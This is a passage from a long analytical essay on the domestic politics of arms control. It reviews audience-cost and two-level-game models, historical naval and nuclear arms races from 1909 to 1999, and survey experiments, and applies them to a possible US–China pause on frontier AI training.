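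Observers should also be careful about inferring what a public wants from what it punishes. A drop in approval after a failed threat could reflect punishment for backing down, or it could reflect a belligerence cost, which is the loss of support for having made a threat at all. *The accountability of politicians in international crises and the nature of audience cost* models voters who reward and punish leaders in order to influence what they do. The pattern of rewards and punishments need not have any direct connection to whether those voters wanted war or peace beforehand, so a leader who loses support after backing down hasn't necessarily disappointed a hawkish public.

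### Bargaining abroad and at home

Audience-cost models concern threats made in a crisis. Restraint in an AI race would more likely involve an agreement, which both leaders would need to get approved at home. The political scientist Robert Putnam described such negotiations in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) as a game played at two levels. A leader bargains with the foreign government and also with the legislators, parties and interest groups at home whose consent the deal needs. Putnam called the agreements that would win that consent a country's win-set. A deal is possible only where the two countries' win-sets overlap.

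Hawks at home can help a leader negotiate better terms, but if they restrict the leader too much, they make agreement impossible. Suppose the United States and China are negotiating a joint pause in training the largest AI models. The US Senate would accept up to six months and the Chinese leadership would insist on at least four, so both would accept any length from four to six months. If American hawks bring the Senate's limit down to five, the president can truthfully tell Beijing that six is impossible, and may get a shorter pause as a result. The economist Thomas Schelling had noticed this advantage of a constrained negotiator. But if the hawks bring the limit down to three, no length is acceptable to both sides and there is no deal.

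Putnam also distinguished leaders who choose to break an agreement from those who sign in good faith but cannot deliver. The rival may struggle to tell which has happened, so a failed ratification can look like bad faith and make the next agreement harder to reach. Each leader therefore has some interest in the other's popularity at home. A concession that Chinese negotiators chose for its appeal to wavering senators would do more to secure a pause than an equally valuable one that nobody in Washington noticed.

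Putnam's basic model assumes that the people who must consent to an agreement know roughly what it contains and can compare it with having none. But most senators, let alone most voters, could not judge for themselves whether inspectors would detect a hidden training run. They would have to take someone's word for it, so their consent would depend partly on who was asking for it.

### Why a hawk may find peace easier to sell

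Richard Nixon's opening to China is the standard example of a hawk making peace. Ronald Reagan's arms agreement with the Soviet Union is another, and Donald Trump's dealings with Beijing may be a third. Alex Cukierman and Mariano Tommasi offered an explanation in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (1998). In their model, a leader knows more than voters about whether circumstances favour a policy. Voters know the leader's general leanings but can't be sure whether a particular proposal reflects circumstances or personal taste.

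Suppose voters think a rival is equally likely to be trustworthy or untrustworthy. A hawk proposes an agreement 90 percent of the time when the rival is trustworthy and 10 percent of the time when it isn't. Voters who hear the hawk's proposal should then be 90 percent confident that the rival is trustworthy. A dove proposes an agreement every time the rival is trustworthy and 80 percent of the time when it isn't, so the dove's proposal should raise their confidence only to about 56 percent, even if the dove is telling the truth.

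Tyler Cowen and Daniel Sutter reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Why Only Nixon Could Go to China*. A leader's reputation for disliking a policy helps win support for it when the public's doubts are about facts, such as whether the rival will cheat. It helps much less when people object to the policy itself. Voters who oppose any accommodation with China on principle would learn nothing useful from a hawk's change of mind.

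These models explain why voters would accept a hawk's agreement, but a leader must first risk a conciliatory gesture, a problem Kenneth Schultz studied in *The Politics of Risking Peace* (2005). A rival may exploit the gesture, and voters who then see the rival as dangerous will want a hawk in charge. A dove whose gesture fails is therefore likely to lose office, while a hawk can more easily survive. Schultz found that hawks, especially moderate ones, are better placed at home to start cooperation with a rival they distrust, but that doves are better at getting the rival to keep cooperating. The rival has more reason to expect that a dove will still want the arrangement in a few years.

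In Schultz's model, voters can see whether the gesture worked and can replace the leader in response. That assumption may be optimistic for AI, because a rival could exploit a pause for months before anyone outside its laboratories knew.

### What a dove pays for a treaty

If doves were simply unable to make peace, the United States would have no arms control treaties negotiated by Democrats. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, argue that doves can succeed but have to pay more. In their model, each politician wants a certain level of military effort, given what the rival spends. If *m* is the share of national resources that goes to the military and *f* is the rival's share, a politician's payoff is

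(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *f*).

The first part is what remains for everything else. The second is the country's share of an international prize, weighted by the politician's hawkishness, *g*.

Suppose the rival spends 10 percent and the country spends 20 percent. A hawk with a *g* of 0.9 is content with that, but would want to cut to about 16 percent if the rival halved its spending. A dove with a *g* of 0.4 wants to cut to 10 percent even if the rival doesn't cut. When the hawk signs a treaty, legislators can infer that the rival is likely to comply. They can't infer this from the dove's signature, because the dove would have wanted the cuts anyway. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz call this the dove's credibility gap.

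Very strong hawks have no such gap, but they also sign no treaties, because they won't make even the smallest cuts the rival would accept. Moderate hawks have the advantage, as in Schultz's earlier model.

A dove needs someone credible to vouch for the deal. The model includes an endorser, a legislator who specialises in defence and knows as much as the president about whether the rival will comply. Most other legislators don't know and follow the endorser. Defence specialists tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues, so the dove must choose between a treaty with shallow cuts, which the endorser will support, and one with deeper cuts, which the endorser won't. The legislature must sometimes reject the deeper treaty even when it is safe, because otherwise doves would also propose such treaties when they were unsafe.

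The president can escape this choice with a side payment, which is something given to domestic opponents of an agreement to win their consent, usually military spending that the treaty doesn't restrict. An endorsement bought this way can still persuade other legislators. The endorser knows whether the rival is likely to cheat and would demand a larger payment to support an unsafe treaty. Other legislators can see what the president paid, so they can infer from a moderate payment that the deal is probably sound.

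Kreps, Saunders and Schultz list 15 arms control agreements that the United States signed with the Soviet Union or Russia, some of which included other countries. Republican presidents signed nine, and all nine won approval, though two took at least 14 years. Democrats signed six, of which four won approval. With so few cases, the difference in success rates is not statistically significant, and the size of the majorities is more informative.

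| Treaty and year signed | Party of the president who signed | Senate vote | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | Democratic | 80–19 | 83% | 76% |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile, 1972 | Republican | 88–2 | 98% | 98% |
| SALT II, 1979 | Democratic | Withdrawn | – | – |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces, 1987 | Republican | 93–5 | 98% | 91% |
| START I, 1991 | Republican | 93–6 | 98% | 88% |
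| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | Democratic | 48–51 | 100% | 7% |
| Moscow Treaty (SORT), 2002 | Republican | Unanimous | 100% | 100% |
| New START, 2010 | Democratic | 71–26 | 90% | 32% |

Democratic senators supported treaties from presidents of either party. Republicans were much less willing to support a Democratic president's treaty in 1999, when the Senate voted on the Comprehensive Test Ban, and in 2010 than in 1963. That could reflect growing polarisation as much as doubts about dovish presidents. The two motives can't be distinguished in the model, because a senator who wants to deny the president a victory behaves just like one who is more hawkish.

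Bargaining over particular treaties shows more clearly what leaders concede to win hawks' support. To win military support for the SALT I agreements of 1972, Nixon backed a new submarine and a new bomber, which his adviser Henry Kissinger later said the administration had been "determined to do anyway". Jimmy Carter had more difficulty with SALT II. He had cancelled the bomber and spoken of eliminating nuclear weapons, and hawks in his own party distrusted him. His best hope of an endorsement was Sam Nunn, a Democratic senator with a reputation for expertise on defence. Carter had asked for military spending to rise by 3 percent a year after inflation, but Nunn and two colleagues demanded at least 4 to 5 percent. Carter resisted for months, then announced about 4 percent on 12 December 1979. Within weeks the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, and he withdrew the treaty. The historian Dan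 Caldwell thinks the Senate would have approved it if it had voted in August.

Barack Obama expected an easier time with New START, which resembled the Moscow Treaty that the Senate had approved unanimously under George W. Bush. He promised $80 billion to modernise nuclear weapons, then raised the total to about $85 billion over ten years after Republicans gained seats in the 2010 elections. Jon Kyl, the Republican he had courted most, withdrew his support anyway. Bob Corker, another Republican, endorsed the treaty, and it passed.

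These comparisons support the theory but don't prove it. Relations with Moscow were worse under Carter and Obama than when Nixon and Bush signed their treaties, and New START had a newly negotiated inspection system for senators to examine. But the side payments are documented, and because of them a dove may sign deeper cuts and still end up with more total military effort than a moderate would have.

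Voters play little part in this model. Just before the vote on New START, a Pew survey found that most Americans supported the treaty but that 83 percent had heard little or nothing about it. The pressure on Obama came from senators, and a hawkish legislature may matter more than a hawkish public for this kind of agreement.

An AI agreement would probably require more side payments than one on missiles. Few interest groups care about missile limits, whereas AI companies already spend heavily on campaigns and have their own experts, who could contradict the president's. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz note that in trade, such groups increase the number of people who need side payments and reduce the president's advantage in information. Moscow doesn't seem to have objected to the spending that Carter and Obama offered, but if Washington bought votes for a pause in frontier AI with money for military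 AI, Beijing might reasonably doubt the pause's value.

### Secrecy and excuses

A leader who can't risk displeasing the public may try to hide restraint. If the public never learns of it, *h* is 0 and the threshold returns to 0.5. But if there is a 20 percent chance in each round that the public finds out and imposes a penalty of 5 on the leader, the expected penalty is 1, and the threshold is 0.75 again. The public also can't punish a leader for breaking a secret promise, and a leader who hides restraint from voters must still find a way to show it to the rival.

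Shuhei Kurizaki's *Efficient Secrecy* (2007) makes the case for secret diplomacy. Fearon's model implies that threats should be public, since only a public threat makes it hard for a leader to back down. In Kurizaki's model, the rival leader also answers to a domestic public, and publics punish only the capitulations they see. A public threat therefore makes it humiliating for the rival to give way, and so less likely. A private threat is less credible, but the rival can yield to it without being punished at home, so it can work just as well with less danger of an unnecessary war. The same reasoning favours asking a rival privately to slow down, since a government that would refuse a public ultimatum might accept a quiet request.

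American presidents seem to understand the risks of publicity. Matthew Baum's *Going Private* (2004) examined US behaviour in international crises from 1946 to 1994 and found that presidents spoke publicly less often when the national security interests at stake were modest. Public attention makes a bad outcome more politically damaging, and presidents can't fully predict how an attentive public will react. The stakes of superintelligence are high, so a president who believed in its dangers might find it harder to stay quiet than Baum's findings suggest.

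Leaders can also back out of a threat after publicly committing to it. Snyder and Borghard list some of the excuses they can give: the rival's action was not quite what the threat covered, a concession elsewhere made a response unnecessary, or circumstances have changed. The Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending it fighter aircraft. A public that cares mainly about results may be relieved by such an explanation.

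Excuses help a leader who wants to retreat from a threat, but they also weaken promises of restraint. If a leader who breaks a promise has an even chance of explaining it away, the expected penalty in the payoff example falls from 1 to 0.5, and the threshold at *h* = 1 rises from 0.67 to about 0.71. Accusing the rival of cheating first would be an especially convenient excuse in an AI race, because outsiders could rarely check the claim.

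## Arms races in which the public pressed for more, 1909 to 1999

Britain's government gave way to demands at home for more weapons in 1909, and President Eisenhower mostly resisted them after 1957. Four later presidents agreed on limits with Moscow or exchanged cuts with it, and a fifth failed to get a treaty through the Senate. The pressure for more weapons seldom came from voters alone. Much of it came from admirals, senators and party rivals, and in the 1980s a large popular movement opposed more weapons.

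### "We want eight": Britain in 1909

In 1909 Britain and Germany were competing to build dreadnoughts, the big-gun battleships that had made older ones obsolete. Britain's rule was to have more modern battleships than the next two naval powers combined. Germany's published timetable would give it 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. Then reports arrived that German yards were starting ships early, and the Admiralty feared that Germany would have 17 or even 21 by that date, against Britain's 18.

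In 1909 the opposition and much of the press demanded that Britain's Liberal government order eight large warships at once, with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". The government had ordered only two the year before. In the cabinet, David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill thought four were enough, while Reginald McKenna, the minister for the navy, asked for six and then eight. The government ordered four, reserved the right to order four more, and in July decided to build those as well. Churchill joked that the Admiralty had wanted six and the economisers four, "and we finally compromised on eight" (quoted in International Churchill Society, 2017). The eight were six battleships and two battlecruisers, and Australia and New Zealand paid for two more battlecruisers.

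The historian Matthew Seligmann shows in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* that the alarm rested on real intelligence. In October 1908 the British naval attaché in Berlin confirmed that Germany had awarded two battleship contracts about six months early. Trevor Dawson, an arms company executive who gathered intelligence for the Admiralty, walked out on the ice in front of a Danzig shipyard and saw work under way on a battleship whose contract was not due until April. Other informants described a huge expansion at Krupp, which made the guns. The director of naval intelligence concluded that Germany could lay down eight or nine battleships a year, while the Admiralty put Britain's maximum at six.

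The reports were accurate but the conclusion was wrong. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German naval programme, admitted in March 1909 that he had promised contracts for two ships early, but said he had done it to get a better price. Neither ship entered service early. German yards still needed 36 to 40 months to build a large warship, partly because armour plate arrived late and the navy kept changing its designs. British informants had seen the excellent workshops but not the delays. Germany had ten dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912 and did not reach 21 until after war broke out.

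Some ministers seem to have acted on their own judgement as well as under public pressure. McKenna had come to the Admiralty as a cost-cutter, and Seligmann takes his willingness to resign over the ships as proof that he believed the reports. The senior admirals threatened to resign too. Lloyd George called the evidence "contractors' gossip". The danger was exaggerated, as he thought, but he was wrong about the early contracts.

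McKenna also told Parliament that Britain had already tried restraint, according to Hansard's *Shipbuilding Naval Policy*, the record of the July debate. He said Britain had laid down eight large armoured ships in three years to encourage others to slow down, while Germany had laid down eleven. He cited Italian and Austrian plans for four ships each as a further reason to build. The concession of four extra ships didn't satisfy the opposition, whose spokesman, Arthur Lee, called them "better than nothing" and complained that work on their keels would not begin until April.

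Hansard (1910) records that McKenna presented naval estimates of £40.6 million in March 1910 and called the total gigantic. Lloyd George's budget had raised taxes to pay for both the navy and social reform, but the House of Lords had rejected it, and the Liberals had lost their majority in the election that followed. Talks on a naval agreement with Germany failed. Germany kept building ships and passed another navy law in 1912, but Britain was still well ahead when war came.

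### Eisenhower and the missile gap

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. A month later a committee named after its first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither, warned President Dwight Eisenhower in a secret report that the Soviet Union might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. The committee recommended about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, more than half of it on fallout shelters. That would have raised annual defence spending by nearly a fifth. The findings leaked to the *Washington Post* in December. Democrats demanded the full text, but Eisenhower refused to release it.

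Eisenhower had evidence that the public lacked. American U-2 spy planes had flown over the Soviet Union since 1956. They had disproved an earlier claim that Moscow was far ahead in bombers, and they had found no large deployment of missiles. But he couldn't mention the flights, which violated Soviet airspace. The evidence made him confident that the alarm was exaggerated, but he couldn't be certain, because the flights covered only part of the country and his own intelligence agencies were forecasting hundreds of Soviet missiles within a few years.

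Eisenhower rejected the shelter programme and most of the extra money. As concessions, he sped up several missile programmes, set up NASA and paid for more science education. Defence spending rose from about $45 billion in fiscal year 1957 to $48 billion in 1960, little more than inflation.

Eisenhower's restraint may have hurt his party. Democrats made large gains in the 1958 congressional elections, though a recession had also hurt the Republicans. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on the claim that Eisenhower had allowed a "missile gap" to open, and beat Vice President Richard Nixon by about 0.2 percentage points. In an election that close, almost any issue could have made the difference. Eisenhower himself had less to fear than most presidents, because he was a victorious general and the Constitution barred him from a third term.

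The first successful American spy satellite returned its film in August 1960. By September 1961, after more satellite photography, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles, and the true number was lower. The missile gap was in America's favour. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had encouraged the scare by boasting about mass production. After Washington made his weakness public, he tried to put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to compensate. Kennedy went ahead with a large missile programme even though its main public justification had disappeared.

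### Kennedy and the test ban

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the two countries close to nuclear war. In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude towards the Soviet Union. He announced new talks in Moscow on banning nuclear tests, and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. This promise was the kind of small, checkable first step that Osgood had recommended the year before. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. Within weeks Khrushchev accepted a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

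Kennedy had wanted to ban underground tests as well. According to Steven Miller (1984) in *Politics over Promise*, he gave that up because he could not persuade the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, and did not think the Senate would approve a treaty without their support. Inspection was another obstacle, because distant monitors could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and the United States wanted more visits to suspicious sites than the Soviet Union would allow.

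Even for the limited treaty, the Joint Chiefs asked for four assurances: an active programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better equipment for detecting Soviet violations. Kennedy gave them all four. Early letters to Congress were heavily against the treaty, but by September polls found about 80 percent of the public in favour, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

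Kennedy's reputation helped. He had run for president as a critic of American weakness, and most people thought he had made Khrushchev back down over Cuba. As part of the settlement, he had secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. If the public had known, it might have trusted him less in 1963.

The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but Miller finds that it did little to constrain the superpowers' weapons programmes. After the treaty, the United States carried out more tests underground than it had carried out in total before.

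### Nixon's agreements of 1972

Nixon won the presidency in 1968 after promising to restore American nuclear superiority. He wanted an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, which would shoot down incoming warheads, and his defense secretary, Melvin Laird, planned 12 sites. Congress was far less keen, and in August 1969 funding for the first phase survived in the Senate only because the vice president broke a 50–50 tie.

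*The Purposes of Arms Control* describes the unusual alliance that resulted. Officials at the State Department and the arms control agency wanted a treaty limiting ABM systems because they thought the systems would encourage each side to strike first. Laird, by contrast, thought America's technical lead made missile defence a good investment. But once he doubted that Congress would pay for it, he also supported strict limits, to keep the Soviet Union from building defences that the United States would lack. When Congress later seemed more willing to pay, he tried to get the United States four sites for every Soviet one.

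The ABM Treaty of 1972 allowed each side two sites, later reduced to one. Laird's camp won the right to continue research and some testing, and a clause that let either side withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. The treaty's supporters could therefore see it as either a permanent ban or a pause until conditions improved. The United States used the withdrawal clause 30 years later.

A second agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. Miller argues that Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger did not pursue such a limit partly because Laird and the Joint Chiefs opposed it and would have demanded too much in return for their support. The military demanded a broad modernisation programme, including the submarine and bomber mentioned earlier, in return for backing the agreements Nixon did sign. Between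 1971 and 1980 the number of American warheads doubled and the number of Soviet ones tripled.

The agreements did Nixon little political harm in 1972. They made him look like a peacemaker when critics were attacking him over Vietnam. However, Senator Henry Jackson persuaded Congress to insist on equal numbers in any later treaty. Nixon's successors had more trouble. Gerald Ford, facing a challenge from Ronald Reagan for the 1976 Republican nomination, stopped using the word "détente" and put a nearly finished agreement on hold, which he came to regret. When Jimmy Carter finally signed that agreement, SALT II, even senators who sympathised with it were glad to avoid a vote.

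Miller thinks this inconsistency reflected the public's own. Americans feared both nuclear war and the Soviet Union, and the political mood depended on which fear was stronger. They liked arms control in general but often disliked particular agreements, and many wanted both negotiated limits and military superiority.

### The freeze movement and the missile treaty of 1987

Fear of nuclear war was stronger in the early 1980s. A campaign for a nuclear freeze called on both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. As many as a million people rallied in New York in June 1982, and the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983. Supporters of a freeze had seemed slightly eccentric at the 1980 Democratic convention, but by early 1984 all but one of the party's presidential candidates had endorsed it.

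Reagan, by then president, opposed the freeze because he thought it would lock in Soviet advantages. He had taken office as a leading critic of agreements with Moscow and was spending heavily on new weapons. His language became more conciliatory in January 1984, an election year, and historians disagree about how much the freeze movement influenced the change. Reagan also sincerely disliked nuclear weapons. The movement had lost much of its strength before any treaty was reached, and the talks made little progress until Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in 1985.

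In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles and the United States about 850, and each side sent inspectors to the other's bases. Some conservatives accused Reagan of falling for Soviet propaganda, but only five senators voted against the treaty. Over the next two years Moscow withdrew its troops from Afghanistan and reduced its forces in Eastern Europe.

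### Hawks, doves and regime type

Reagan's success fits the theory that hawks can most easily win public support for peace, but Gorbachev, who contributed at least as much, was a dove. Michael Goldfien tries to explain both cases in *To Agree or Not to Agree* (2025). To make peace with a rival, a leader has to be willing to deal and able to win support at home. Doves are more willing, while hawks are more believable when they tell the public that a deal is wise. In a democracy, voters can remove the leader, so being believed matters more and hawks have the advantage. A leader who does not face elections has less need to convince the public, so the dove's willingness matters more.

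Each side should therefore prefer to negotiate with a hawk if the other side is a democracy, because a hawk can deliver a deal, and with a dove if it is an autocracy, because a dove wants one. Mao Zedong told Nixon that he preferred rightists, because they could do what people on the left only talked about. In 1986 Nixon, long out of office, urged Gorbachev to negotiate with Reagan instead of waiting for a softer president.

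In the first of Goldfien's two cases, Americans' approval of Carter's Soviet policy fell as he sought cooperation, but their approval of Reagan's rose when he did the same. Gorbachev replaced his hard-line foreign minister and promoted advisers who favoured cooperation, apparently without worrying about his own public. Goldfien finds no evidence that Reagan thought Soviet public opinion would stop Gorbachev from keeping his word. Gorbachev's popularity in America also made it easier for Reagan to cooperate. By December 1987, twice as many Americans viewed Gorbachev favourably as unfavourably.

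The second case is the peace between Egypt and Israel. Menachem Begin, a hard-liner elected in 1977, agreed to return the Sinai Peninsula. Many Israelis reasoned that if even Begin accepted this, there must be no alternative. Just before parliament voted on the Camp David accords, 75 percent of Israelis supported them. Egypt's ruler, Anwar Sadat, pressed on even though several ministers resigned. His security forces broke up student protests. Sadat had wanted a strong Israeli partner, though he found Begin exasperating to negotiate with.

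The two rivalries differed in geography, in the balance of power and in whether territory was at stake, so none of these factors is likely to explain both outcomes. But both cases paired a democratic hawk with an autocratic dove, and both succeeded, so they cannot show how often that pairing fails or whether a different one would have worked. Goldfien recommends studying the full set of international rivalries to find out.

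The theory may also understate the difficulties that doves face in autocracies. Goldfien argues that a hawk has no special advantage with senior party figures, because they already know as much as the leader about the rival. But well-informed people can still oppose a deal. According to Miller, Soviet officials told the Carter administration that Leonid Brezhnev had "spilled political blood" to get an arms accord accepted in 1974. Islamist militants in the Egyptian army assassinated Sadat in 1981, partly because of the peace with Israel. Hard-liners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in 1991, for reasons that went well beyond arms control.

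Goldfien concludes that it may take a fairly hawkish Western leader to make peace with China, but that a dovish leader in Beijing could be just as important.

### The cuts of 1991

The failed coup against Gorbachev raised fears that the Soviet Union would lose control of its nuclear weapons. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove others from ships and take its bombers off constant alert. He asked the Soviet Union to take similar steps. Eight days later Gorbachev announced that it would, and added a one-year pause in nuclear testing. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, announced further cuts in January 1992.

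A small group of officials had prepared the American plan in about three weeks. Neither side signed a treaty, so there was no Senate vote for opponents to delay. Hawks also had less to object to than in earlier cases, because the Soviet military alliance in Eastern Europe had dissolved and General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, supported the cuts. In the same speech, Bush asked Congress to pay for a new bomber and missile defences.

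The informal arrangement included no inspections, so nobody outside Russia could say with confidence how many short-range weapons it had left. American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all its promises. Still, the two governments withdrew thousands of weapons within a few years, much faster than they had by treaty.

### The Senate's refusal of 1999

President Bill Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996. It would have banned the underground tests that Kennedy's treaty allowed. The public strongly supported it, but it needed two-thirds of the Senate and did not win even a majority.

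Adam Bower (2008), in *An Invitation to Struggle*, puts much of the blame on the White House. Clinton called the treaty a priority but did little to promote it, and appointed no senior official to lead the campaign. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, would not let it out of committee without concessions on other issues. Senator Jon Kyl, another Republican, quietly organised opposition while Democrats demanded a vote. In September 1999 the Republican leader suddenly offered them one, with only ten hours of debate. After so many demands, the Democrats felt unable to refuse, and they hoped that public opinion would persuade moderate Republicans.

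Some opponents sincerely doubted that the laboratories could keep old warheads reliable without testing them, or that monitors would detect every foreign test. The laboratory directors were lukewarm about the treaty, and Clinton's offer of safeguards came too late to reassure many senators. Other opponents wanted to defeat Clinton, whom the Senate had failed to remove from office earlier that year. Public support for the treaty gave them little reason to hesitate, since few voters follow technical treaties closely enough to punish a senator over one.

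Clinton had done better two years earlier with the Chemical Weapons Convention. He withdrew it in 1996 because it was heading for defeat. He then campaigned for it personally, made concessions to Helms and the Republican leader, and recruited retired generals and the chemical industry to support it. Senator Richard Lugar, a respected Republican, won over doubtful colleagues. A poll commissioned by the treaty's supporters also made some Republicans worry about appearing to favour poison gas. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26.

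The treaty's defeat in 1999 did not restart testing. The United States kept to the moratorium it had begun in 1992, and Russia ratified the treaty in 2000. But the United States had lost a chance to make the halt in testing binding.

### Reputation, side payments, secrecy and verification

| | Leader's reputation | Side payments | Secrecy | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1909 | Navy minister known as a cost-cutter | None | Secret intelligence fed the alarm | None agreed |
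| Eisenhower, 1957–60 | Victorious general | Faster missile programmes | Spy flights he could not mention | Spy planes, then satellites |
| Kennedy, 1963 | Tough after Cuba | Underground tests, laboratories | Hidden promise on Turkey | Each side's own detectors |
| Nixon, 1972 | Hawk | New submarine and bomber | Private talks with Moscow | Mainly satellites |
| Reagan, 1987 | Hawk | Few, after a large build-up | Little | Satellites and inspectors |
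| Bush, 1991 | Cautious, close to the military | Requests for a bomber and missile defences | Plan prepared by a few officials | None agreed |
| Clinton, 1999 | Weak among Republicans | Safeguards, offered late | Opponents organised quietly | In dispute |

A reputation for toughness helped Kennedy, Nixon and Reagan, but Clinton's two treaties show that it wasn't decisive. His reputation was the same in 1997 and 1999, and Republicans controlled the Senate both times. The Senate approved the 1997 treaty, when he had credible allies, and rejected the 1999 treaty, when he didn't. This fits the earlier model, in which a dove needs someone else to vouch for a deal.

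Concessions made to win support for arms agreements usually worked, but they also shifted the competition to areas the agreements didn't limit. Kennedy's test ban treaty led to more underground testing, and Nixon's freeze on launchers left room for thousands of new warheads. Anyone judging these agreements only by what they limited would overestimate how much restraint there was.

Secrecy was most useful at the start, when it let Nixon bargain and Bush act before opponents could organise. But it hurt Eisenhower, who could not show the public why he was calm, and it was little help to a president who needed 67 senators to approve a treaty.

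Verification made agreements easier to defend, though leaders sometimes made it possible by leaving out whatever was hard to check. Kennedy left underground tests out of the test ban, and the ABM Treaty did not restrict laboratory research. Bush's 1991 cuts needed no verification because he was giving up weapons the United States no longer needed, whatever Moscow did.

### The sceptics' case

Some former officials doubt that arms control achieved much even when politics allowed it. In *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (2026), David Trachtenberg, a former Pentagon official, calls it a myth that rivals will follow if the United States holds back. His colleague Michaela Dodge argues that agreements result from better relations rather than cause them, which would make a treaty hardest to get when it is most needed.

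Two other speakers at the same symposium described how rivals had cheated or exploited agreements. Robert Joseph recalled that in 1987 a Soviet negotiator asked to saw a few inches off some missile launchers and keep them for farm work. The American negotiator agreed, and the launchers later went to a nuclear-armed ally. Susan Koch described a study of four violations of disarmament obligations, by Germany after the First World War, the Soviet Union, Iraq and North Korea. Only the Soviet case ended well. Moscow had built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia in breach of the ABM Treaty. It denied the breach for years, then admitted it and dismantled enough of the radar to make it useless.

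Several of the cases above support the sceptics. Germany did not respond to Britain's smaller programmes before 1909, and the Soviet arsenal grew quickly after 1972. The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019, after Washington accused Russia of building a banned missile. But a study of violations cannot show how often governments comply, and Moscow did match American steps in 1963 and 1991. It had its own reasons both times, which is consistent with Dodge's argument but also means that an American offer could succeed when the rival was ready for one.

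Miller was also disappointed by the record but blamed American politics more than the Soviet Union. He thought that by 1984 satellites had made cheating much easier to detect and Moscow had shown that it could negotiate seriously, yet American officials and senators kept weakening or blocking agreements. The two explanations are compatible, because a president who has to satisfy hawks at home will tend to propose limits that restrict the military only slightly, and a rival can then comply without giving up much.

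### Famous cases and countable weapons

These episodes are well known but not a representative sample. Most involve the United States and the Soviet Union, and each had special circumstances, such as the shock of the Cuban missile crisis or the collapse of Soviet power. Leaders who wanted restraint but never dared to propose it are harder to find in the historical record, so the list probably makes restraint look easier than it was. Nuclear weapons also made it less dangerous to fall slightly behind, because each superpower could destroy the other even with a smaller arsenal. A leader who expects AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage would have more reason to fear falling slightly behind.

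AI is also harder to count than battleships or missiles. A battleship took two or three years to build on a slipway in plain view. Satellites could photograph missile silos, and inspectors could watch missiles being destroyed. An AI model is software, so deleting one copy doesn't prove that no others exist. Outsiders can estimate how many advanced chips a country has and can see its largest data centres, but they learn only the country's capacity from this and not how it is being used. The Admiralty relied on similar evidence in 1909, when it wrongly inferred from Krupp's new workshops that Germany would build faster.

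Limits on hardware would also let AI developers get more from the same chips by finding better training methods, just as both superpowers in the 1970s kept roughly the same number of launchers but put more warheads on them. The ABM Treaty could leave research alone because a working defence needed large radars and interceptors that satellites would detect, but research is much of what an AI pause would have to slow. The best argument for optimism is that few companies can make the chips for the visible data centres that Katzke and Futerman describe, so an agreement on computing power might be almost as easy to check as one on missile launchers.

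Governments in an AI race would also have less time to check an alarm. In 1909 McKenna waited four months before committing Britain to the second four ships, and told Parliament that the delay had done no harm. If Chinese developers are only six or seven months behind American ones, an American government that waited four months before responding to a false report would have used up more than half of its lead.

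## Survey experiments on whether publics punish restraint

History rarely shows how a public would have reacted if its leader had chosen differently. In a survey experiment, researchers write several versions of a story, usually about an international crisis, and give each respondent one at random. Respondents then rate the leader in the story. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a large difference in their ratings probably comes from the difference between the stories.

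With 600 people in each of two groups, a gap of less than about six percentage points could easily arise by chance. Respondents are also judging an invented leader on a few sentences, so the experiments are better at showing what makes a penalty larger or smaller than at predicting how many votes a real leader would lose.

### The price of an empty threat

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence of audience costs. Tomz told 1,127 American adults about a country that invades its neighbour. In one version, the president says the United States will stay out, and it does. In another, he threatens to push the invaders out with American troops, then does nothing when they keep going. The invasion succeeds in both versions.

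Roughly half of the people who read about the empty threat disapproved of the president, compared with about a third of those whose president had stayed out, a difference of 16 percentage points. The difference grew when the president escalated further before retreating, and was especially clear among politically active people. Researchers later repeated the experiment in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, and found a penalty in all seven. In surveys of 5,375 Chinese adults in 2014 and 2015, respondents also disapproved of empty threats, so audience costs don't seem to depend on elections.

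The 16 points measure the added disapproval for breaking a threat, not for restraint itself. The president who stayed out also showed restraint, and only a third of respondents disapproved of him.

Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that to predict what a president will do, we have to compare the penalty for backing down with the penalty for going to war, which Tomz did not measure. They ran two large American experiments that covered every outcome of a crisis, including war. A president who would lose 16 points by retreating and 25 by fighting a bloody war still has a political reason to retreat.

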